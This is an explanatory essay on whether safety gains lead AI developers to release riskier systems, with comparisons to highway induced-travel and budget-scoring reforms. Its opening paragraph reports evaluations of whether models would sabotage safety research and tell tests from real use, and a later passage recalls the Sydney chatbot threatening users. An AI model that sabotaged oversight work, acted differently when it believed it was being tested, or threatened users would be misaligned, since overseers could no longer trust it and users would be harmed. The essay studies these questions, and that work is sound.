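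Evaluators also study how the models themselves adapt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether they could tell such simulations from real use. Anthropic has also developed more detailed measurements of test awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tracks whether people can oversee newer models as effectively as older ones. Highway agencies, by contrast, mostly kept using traffic models that left out induced travel long after researchers had measured it.

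Research on users is also growing, including studies that use records of real conversations with chatbots. The experiments on recruiters, radiologists and consultants show that researchers know how to measure over-reliance. But the standard tests that a new model must pass rarely include such measurements. One likely reason is the time they take. A computer can run thousands of capability tests overnight, while a trial of how people's habits change over several months may not finish before the company has replaced the model.

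## Do safety gains lead AI developers to build and release riskier systems?

Safety gains may lead AI developers to build and release riskier systems, but nobody seems to have measured how often or by how much. Developers can respond to a safety fix, as can attackers, users and AI models. If a new method makes a model less likely to go wrong, its developer may release it sooner or build a more powerful one. In theory, this could cancel the whole safety gain or even increase the overall risk, but the theory depends on assumptions that researchers dispute, and there is little evidence from practice.

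### How a careful lab can undo safety work

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled the simplest case, a single lab with no competitors. People outside the lab do some amount of safety work, S, and the lab then chooses the capability, C, of the system it releases. The system either kills everyone or is safe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls with more capability and rises with more safety work.

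The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the worth of life without the system. It therefore picks the C that maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small increase in capability raises the value of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops adding capability when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, it releases nothing. Once S exceeds k, each extra unit of safety work leads the lab to add one unit of capability. The table uses k = 1.

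| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Without a limit on capability, safety work increases the risk of catastrophe. Suppose S doubles from 2 to 4. If the lab kept C at 1, the risk would fall from 39% to 22%. Instead, the lab raises C and the risk rises to 53%, an offset share of about 1.8.

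The lab is better off by its own valuation, like the driver with better brakes. But everyone else shares the risk and may value the new system less than the lab does.

If capability has a ceiling, further safety work lowers overall risk again once the lab reaches it. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes today still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer people would die in crashes. Safety work first made flying worth the risk. Later improvements made each flight safer, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

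A lab that overrates safety work does more damage. If it believes that safety work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses a capability of C = 2S − k, where S is the amount of safety work. When S is 2 and k is 1, it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

### Does fear of accidents hold developers back?

In this model, safety work can backfire mainly because the model assumes that fear of accidents now keeps developers far below the capability they would choose if nothing could go wrong. If they are already building as fast as money, chips and staff allow, safety work can't lead them to go faster.

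A reader commented on Trammell's article that developers were not holding back in this way, and perhaps never would. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought developers would likely show more restraint once AI could offer enormous benefits at a large risk. The reader also pointed out that a lot of safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. A test that reveals a danger should make a developer more cautious, whereas a fix that removes one may make them less cautious.

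Even developers who are holding back may offset only part of a safety gain, as racing drivers did when their cars became safer. Trammell also expects this to be the usual result, partly because building a more capable system takes time and the risk is lower in the meantime.

### The climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue against safety measures in a different way. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall later could kill her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

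1. AI will fail badly at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we add safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They think the argument stands up surprisingly well, but they don't extend it to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

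This argument works even if nobody responds to the safety measure. If AI becomes more powerful every year whatever happens, a measure that only delays the first failure makes that failure worse. The argument therefore applies even to developers who are already going as fast as they can, for whom Trammell's model predicts no backfire. A behavioural response would strengthen it, such as the one Cappelen and colleagues suggest, in which AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems.

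Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, unlike causing damage. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, one bad lapse would be enough to cause disaster.

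Mitigators reject the second premise and propose limiting the damage, as a net would limit the harm to a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary precautions of this kind are worthwhile, but think that such precautions would face the same obstacles in a catastrophe and that deaths can't be reversed.

Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone, because we might learn more from a bigger failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument applies again to each new climb, and that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. A harder case for them is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is obviously right. They answer that an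 AI catastrophe is less certain than these attacks and that an early disaster might help prevent a later one, but they concede that such cases need careful weighing.

The argument seems weakest in assuming that an AI company would stop after a disaster, as a climber stops climbing after breaking an ankle. If the company carries on instead, as it may, withholding a safety measure brings the early disaster without preventing the later one.

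How much the first premise matters also depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose that without a safety measure AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, and that with it AI either never fails or fails later and kills a million. The measure then saves lives on average only if its chance of preventing the failure for good is above 99%. If the later failure would kill 20,000, a chance above 50% is enough.

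### What competition adds

Rivalry gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for capability. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled companies that trade safety against performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation has turned their model into an interactive web tool. If researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and share it with every company, each company can build a riskier system than before in the hope of beating its rivals, which can erase the whole safety benefit.

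The exception, again, is when companies are already pushing performance as far as is practical. A safety discovery then always reduces risk. So safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. If they are already fairly careful, a small discovery could be wasted and only a large one is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation is less worried about safety research making things worse overall than Trammell's table suggests. That can happen in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers it "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

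Helping the most careful developer can also reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a subsidy to a lab that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety.

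In this model, more computing power doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because better performance makes it harder to keep safe. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that every 1% gain in performance reduces safety by 1.5%. If a lab doubles the computing power for both, performance rises by 41% but safety falls by 16%. If each 1% gain in performance instead reduces safety by only 0.5%, safety rises by 19%. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

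Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offer some experimental evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

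Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this evidence is weak. The researchers looked for the pattern only after the results did not support either of their planned hypotheses. The effect of a participant's position just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). There was clearer evidence that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so.

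Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference, so cutting the maximum risk by a third did not make people noticeably more reckless. People seemed to choose unsafe development more often when the maximum was only 10%, but in the later rounds that difference wasn't significant either. The players were volunteers competing for small stakes in a game where only the risk-taker could be hurt, so the result is weak evidence of what a company would do.

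### When one company relies on another's safety

A safety rule can also backfire by letting one company leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Both invest in safety and share the revenue.

To see how a rule can backfire, suppose that each of two companies earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, each adds half a unit, because adding more would cost it more than the extra safety would earn. The product's total safety is then 1.

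Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

A stricter rule would avoid this. If the specialist had to reach 1.2, it would lose money doing all the work and would pull out, so the developer would have to contribute. The regulator could also require the developer to add half a unit. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone backfire under a wide range of conditions, while suitable rules on both companies can raise both safety and profits.

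Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfire in a model with one developer and several competing specialists, who lose money when their AI causes an accident. Specialists invest less in safety when the developer invests more, but not by enough to reduce total investment. A minimum standard below the level specialists would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces investment, though a very strict one could drive companies out of the market.

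Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. As with early models of the rebound effect, the choice of equations can determine whether a model predicts that a measure will backfire. Neither study tests its equations against real companies. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophes, so its results are no reassurance to anyone mainly worried about them.

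### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

The most debated real-world case is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make AI do what people want, and it also made AI more useful. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, which, according to the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, performed as well as a model about 100 times its size.

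RLHF could have increased risk in two ways. It made models more capable, which is a side effect. It may also have made companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back, which would be a behavioural response. The public argument has mostly been about how much RLHF sped up AI development, and it doesn't separate the two.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, bringing advanced AI forward by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano thought other companies would have done the same work, that ordinary training on good examples of dialogue would have had a similar effect, and that people would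 soon have noticed how good the models were anyway. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped things up by 1 to 4 weeks.

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding about what counted as AI investment. The critic put the yearly total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would increase it by only 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. But the critic thought this money would do more than most AI investment to advance the most powerful systems.

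The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. If companies can't sell a chatbot that behaves like that, RLHF may have made chatbots marketable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since other chatbots trained without RLHF had fewer faults.

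All of these figures are informed guesses. Even with an exact number of weeks, we could not calculate the offset share without also knowing how much harm RLHF prevented and how much danger the lost weeks added.

### Rules that turn safeguards into permission

Some rules deliberately tie capability to safety. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security also improve (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Under a rule like this, better safeguards allow a company to build or release a more powerful model.

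Suppose a rule allows any model with at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a company's current model is right at the limit. New safeguards halve the risk to 0.5%. The company then releases a more powerful model, which would have carried a 2% risk under the old safeguards and now carries 1%. The added risk cancels the whole reduction, so the offset share is 1, as in Gerald Wilde's theory that drivers return to a target level of risk. If the rule had lowered the limit to 0.75% for the more powerful model, the offset share would have been 0.5.

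The rule still keeps risk under a limit. Without it, the company might have released the more powerful model with the old safeguards and a 2% risk. But unless the limit gets stricter, a safety discovery mainly lets the company release a more capable model.

Anthropic has applied this kind of reasoning to itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

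The delay is evidence that concern about safety now holds back at least one leading developer, which the reader of Trammell's article doubted. It also suggests that better safeguards will help determine when Anthropic builds something more powerful. But six weeks is a short delay, even if Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For safety gains to backfire as Trammell describes, safety concerns must be keeping developers far below the capability they would otherwise choose. This evidence makes it more plausible that riskier systems would offset only part of the safety gains.

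Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that if Anthropic publishes safety methods and attracts talented people by behaving responsibly, competitors will copy it, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, the offset share is negative, because one company's safety work leads others to do more of their own. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

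Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is leading its rivals into both races, and that safety standards at the "top" are still badly inadequate. Amodei's evidence is that rivals became more interested in a practice once job candidates said they had chosen Anthropic because of it. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence comes from the head of the company whose strategy is in question, and it doesn't show that the gain outweighs the acceleration.

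### Did the field overlook this response?

AI safety researchers have recognised this risk. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that pursuing safety goals "can sometimes hasten the onset of AI risks". They used the term *capabilities externalities* for increases in a model's general ability that come from safety work. One of their examples was training on human preferences, since people prefer smarter models. They recommended that researchers measure a new method's effect on general ability as well as on safety.

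They gave the behavioural response much less space. They mentioned the worry that safety work could create a false sense of safety and lead companies to release models earlier, and answered that many companies had no credible safety efforts at the time, but that the field should be on guard in future. That was a reasonable priority in 2022. Their answer resembles the later objection to Trammell's model, since a company that does little about safety is probably not holding back much.

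In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how companies might mistake capability for safety. They scored dozens of language models on general capability, using 12 ordinary tests, and checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on safety tests. The correlations were 79% and 62% for two common measures of how well models satisfy human preferences. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams is about 82%.

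A developer could therefore raise some "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. If it then released the model because of those scores, it would be responding to a safety gain that never happened. Ren and colleagues did not study whether any developer has done this. Their two measures of human preferences are also easy to criticise as measures of safety, because they mostly test how helpful an answer is.

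A safety measure that works could also make a company less careful over time. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Similarly, each AI model a company releases without a disaster may make it harder to argue for stricter checks on the next. Barkett and colleagues draw on three famous accidents, which can show how organisations become less careful but, as they acknowledge, not how often this ends in disaster.

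Researchers had named the problem by 2022 and have modelled it several times since. But they lack a measurement of it, as highway planners did until they began comparing new lanes with traffic. Trammell asked readers for any estimates of how developers respond to safety gains, and none seems to have appeared since. Researchers could estimate this by describing a new AI system to the people who approve releases, randomly varying the strength of its safeguards, and asking how widely they would release it. Their answers might differ from what they would do under pressure from a competitor, but they would provide data for testing the theoretical models.

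## What has made a technical community start counting the response?

Technical communities have mostly started counting the response because of pressure from outside the profession and a rule that forecasters must publish a number. Research alone did little, since highway planners had read about induced travel for decades while their models left it out. A Californian law on traffic, British guidance on road forecasts and the US Congress's rules for costing bills each changed only some parts of the forecaster's job, so they offer a rough test of why the response went uncounted. All three got forecasters to count more of the response, but there is little evidence that their forecasts became more accurate.

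### California turns extra driving into a harm

For decades California judged a road project's effect on traffic by *level of service*, a grade for how freely cars move. In 2013 the legislature passed Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which told state officials to find a better measure. Highways were one concern, but according to Caltrans' *SB 743 at 10*, legislators also thought the old measure made it too hard to build in existing neighbourhoods. The officials chose the total number of miles people drive as the new measure.

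Suppose a new lane cuts the rush-hour delay by four minutes and adds 50 million miles of driving a year. Under the old measure the lane does no harm to traffic, but the new one counts the added miles as harm, which the agency must disclose and, as far as feasible, offset by reducing driving elsewhere.

The California Natural Resources Agency (2017) recorded that some agencies wanted to keep choosing their own measure for highways, and that the draft rules let them. Caltrans, the state highway agency, still adopted the new measure for its own roads. Streetsblog California, a news site that opposes highway expansion, reported in *Caltrans Plans to Measure and Account for New Vehicle Miles* (2019) that the agency had until recently resisted the whole idea of induced demand. The reform also provoked a behavioural response before the requirement took effect in July 2020. Highway builders in Los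 Angeles got three freeway expansions approved in 2019 and two more in early 2020, according to Streetsblog LA's *Metro to Mitigate Increased Driving on Future Freeway Expansion Projects* (2023).

Caltrans also adopted the online calculator that researchers at the University of California, Davis, had used to check earlier highway reviews. Under Caltrans' *Transportation Analysis Framework* (2024), planners adding ordinary or carpool lanes in 37 urban counties must either use the calculator or check their traffic model against it. They must normally give a special justification if their model predicts over 20% less driving than the calculator does.

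The rules have a large gap because they let planners leave out heavy trucks. State guidelines define the harm as "automobile travel", so Caltrans allows planners to cut the calculator's elasticity for interstates from 1.0 to 0.71. The 0.29 reduction is the top of Duranton and Turner's range for trucks' share of the extra traffic. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) gives the example of 20 new lane-miles around Riverside and San Bernardino, where leaving out trucks lowers the calculator's estimate from about 101 million extra miles a year to about 72 million. Yet the state also promotes new lanes as a benefit to freight, as Streetsblog SF's *Environmental Groups File Suit Against I-80 Highway Expansion* (2024) points out.

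### Did highway staff change their minds?

Many people in Californian highway policy still resisted counting the traffic that new lanes attract. Lee (2023) interviewed about 50 people involved in it for *The Policy and Politics of Highway Expansions*. Most no longer denied that this induced travel happens, but everyone who commented on the calculator used to estimate it thought it overestimated the effect of their own project. If the calculator is right on average, they can't all be right. One state official said, "if every project is the exception to the rule, then there is no rule". Others accepted the estimates but called induced travel "a long-term problem, not today's problem". One interviewee thought that engineers resisted because accepting induced travel would change how they saw their entire careers.

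There was also a technical dispute. In 2023 the regional planning body for southern California, which had proposed a large network of toll lanes, asked a panel of experts to review the calculator. The academics tended to accept an elasticity of 1, while the practitioners tended to doubt it. Manville, who ran the panel, sides with the academics on ordinary lanes, arguing that some roads will differ from the average but a planner needs a specific reason to think a particular road is one of them. Manville adds that traffic models are a poor alternative because they tend to underestimate induced travel. The critics have a better case on toll lanes, since Manville knew of no research that had directly measured their effect.

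The widening of Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento was the first major test. Caltrans planned to add 17 lane-miles. The regional traffic model predicted that people would drive less, because some would stop taking a longer route to avoid congestion. The calculator predicted about half a million extra miles of driving a day. A transport official told Lee that they had "a lot more respect" for the regional model, even though it treats the location of houses as fixed.

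Caltrans nevertheless admitted in its environmental documents that driving would increase. State officials approved the project in 2024 with measures to offset less than half of the increase, according to Streetsblog California's *CA Will Continue to Undermine Its Climate Goals by Widening Highways* (2024). Environmental groups sued. In August 2025 a judge predicted that the widening would bring no lasting relief from congestion but ruled that the environmental review met state law (Streetsblog California, *Judge Blasts, Approves, I-80 Causeway Widening Between Davis and Sacramento*, 2025).

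So the law changed what Caltrans had to disclose but didn't stop the road. It may have had more effect by discouraging new proposals, because offsetting 100 million miles of driving is expensive. Lee, Volker and Handy (2026), in *Mitigating VMT from Highway Expansion Projects*, count only six highway expansions that have begun environmental review since Caltrans issued its guidance in 2020. We can't tell whether that is fewer than before without a count for earlier years.

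Pressure for exemptions continues. The California State Assembly's *AB 2059* (2026) would presume that most transport projects in 22 rural counties add no significant driving. It passed two committees without a vote against. The exemption is narrow, though, because it excludes ordinary new highway lanes unless they are needed for safety or evacuation.

Forecasts made under the new rules are closer to the published research than those that omitted induced travel. Nobody seems to have compared one of the new forecasts with the traffic that followed, so it isn't known whether they are more accurate.

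### Britain goes back to look

Britain has made that comparison for more than twenty years. After the advisory committee SACTRA warned about induced traffic in 1994, government guidance moved planners away from *fixed-demand* models, in which drivers can change only their route. Many planners switched to *elastic* models, which add traffic when a journey becomes quicker or cheaper. The newest are *variable-demand* models, which separately predict whether people will travel more often, at a different time, to a different place or by a different mode of transport.

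The national roads agency, National Highways (called Highways England in 2015), has evaluated its major schemes after opening since 2002. Its *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) of Major Schemes* (2015) compares forecasts from fixed and elastic models. With both kinds, traffic came within 15% of the forecast on about 70% of roads. The elastic models made fewer large errors, with traffic within 25% of the forecast on 93% of roads, compared with 81% for the fixed models. Only five schemes had used variable-demand models, and two of those forecasts were out by more than 25%.

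This is only modest support for the reform, because the elastic models were also newer and planners had better data on traffic growth by then. When those models erred, they mostly overestimated traffic, either because they exaggerated the response or because the 2008 recession kept people off the roads. The agency found "no clear evidence" that the newer models had improved forecasts of induced traffic.

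The follow-up studies even suggest that British planners now expect too much induced traffic. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) reports that planners predicted some for 41% of schemes, but evaluators found it at only 24%. But the evaluators' method could easily miss induced traffic. They count the vehicles crossing an imaginary line through several roads before and after a scheme opens. Suppose 100,000 vehicles a day cross the line, the new road attracts 3,000 more, and a recession removes 5,000. The count falls to 98,000, and the evaluators will find the 3,000 only if they know almost exactly how many vehicles the recession removed. In the 2015 analysis, almost none of the widened roads appeared to have attracted new traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the research on whole cities.

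The same studies found that the time drivers saved was worth about £23 billion over the life of the roads, 30% less than forecast. The agency attributes the shortfall to slower growth in traffic, which left fewer people to benefit, rather than to induced traffic. In the small sample where evaluators could compare individual journeys, rush-hour drivers saved about as much time as planners had promised.

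Later studies may be no better at detecting the response. National Highways' *POPE Methodology Note* (2024) schedules the main comparison three years after opening, but induced travel can take up to ten years to build up. National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* adds that evaluators sometimes can't compare forecast and actual traffic because the forecasting documents are missing.

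### Congress asks for a bigger response

American budget forecasters have long allowed for some behavioural responses to taxes, such as people smoking less when the cigarette tax rises. But their conventional estimates hold the size of the economy fixed. *Dynamic scoring* drops that assumption, so if a tax cut leads people to work and invest more, the extra tax they pay reduces the estimated cost of the cut.

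Republicans in the House of Representatives wanted official budget estimates to include a bill's effects on the economy, partly because this would usually make tax cuts look cheaper. From 2003 a House rule required a separate economic analysis of major tax bills. In January 2015 a new rule required the official estimate itself to include the economic effects of any bill that would change revenue or spending by at least 0.25% of national income in a year. Two non-partisan bodies, the Congressional Budget Office and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, produced the estimates.

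Democrats objected that growth forecasts depend on disputed assumptions, and that a majority could use them to hide the cost of its bills. The rule also left out annual spending bills, so estimates under it could include growth from a tax cut but not from money spent on research or roads. Democrats dropped the rule when they took control of the House in 2019.

Two official estimates of the extra revenue from growth after the 2017 tax cuts differed by a factor of four. The Joint Committee put the cuts' conventional cost at $1,456 billion over ten years. It expected faster growth to bring in $451 billion and interest costs to rise by $66 billion, leaving a cost of $1,071 billion. Counting the response therefore reduced the estimated cost by about 26%. The Treasury, whose secretary had promised that the cuts would pay for themselves, published a single page forecasting $1.8 trillion of extra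 revenue. It assumed a growth rate that also depended on deregulation, infrastructure spending and welfare reform.

Counting the response did not always help the party that had asked for it. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits by conventional methods and $2.8 trillion with economic effects included. The office expected the bill to bring some growth, but it also expected the extra borrowing to raise interest rates, which would cost the government more than the extra revenue from growth.

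These estimates are very hard to check, because nobody can observe the same economy without the tax cut. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick came closest for the 2017 law by comparing companies whose taxes fell by different amounts. They concluded in 2024 that companies with larger cuts invested more, but the resulting growth would recover only a small part of the lost revenue. That is strong evidence against the Treasury's figure, but it can't show whether dynamic estimates are generally more accurate than conventional ones.

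### What the reforms have in common

| Reform | Who forced it | Required number | Check afterwards | Evidence of better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 743 | State legislature and planning officials | Extra miles driven | None found | None yet |
| British guidance | Advisory committee, then the transport ministry | Traffic when demand can vary | Yes, by the roads agency | Fewer large errors, but no clear gain on induced traffic |
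| Dynamic scoring | House majority | Cost including economic growth | Only by outside researchers | Too few cases to tell |

California's experience suggests that a community can start counting the response without first persuading its forecasters. Caltrans reported more driving on Interstate 80 while at least one official still believed the model that predicted less. The case also supports the explanation based on models, because the calculator let planners estimate induced travel without fixing the model that left it out. But the incentive to build remained, which may be why the road went ahead.

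Dynamic scoring shows that the reliability of a required estimate depends on who produces it. The Treasury and the Joint Committee both counted the response, but the Treasury, which had a promise to defend, estimated one four times as large. A rule that only tells forecasters to include behaviour could replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

A technical community can start counting the response without outside pressure. Researchers who defend image classifiers made it normal to test defences against adaptive attacks without any law requiring it, probably because a rival could break a published defence within weeks and say so in public, whereas a highway forecast can take a decade to be proved wrong. Floodplain zoning and antibiotic stewardship are less useful comparisons because they mainly try to reduce the response rather than get forecasters to count it.

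AI safety work has some of the same features. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice calls for monitoring after release and, in many cases, outside evaluators. Government institutes also test some models before release, often by agreement with the developer. These measures deal mainly with attackers and with the model itself. None requires a developer to forecast how much less carefully people will check a safer model's answers, or how much sooner the company will release its next model, and then to publish how accurate the forecast was.
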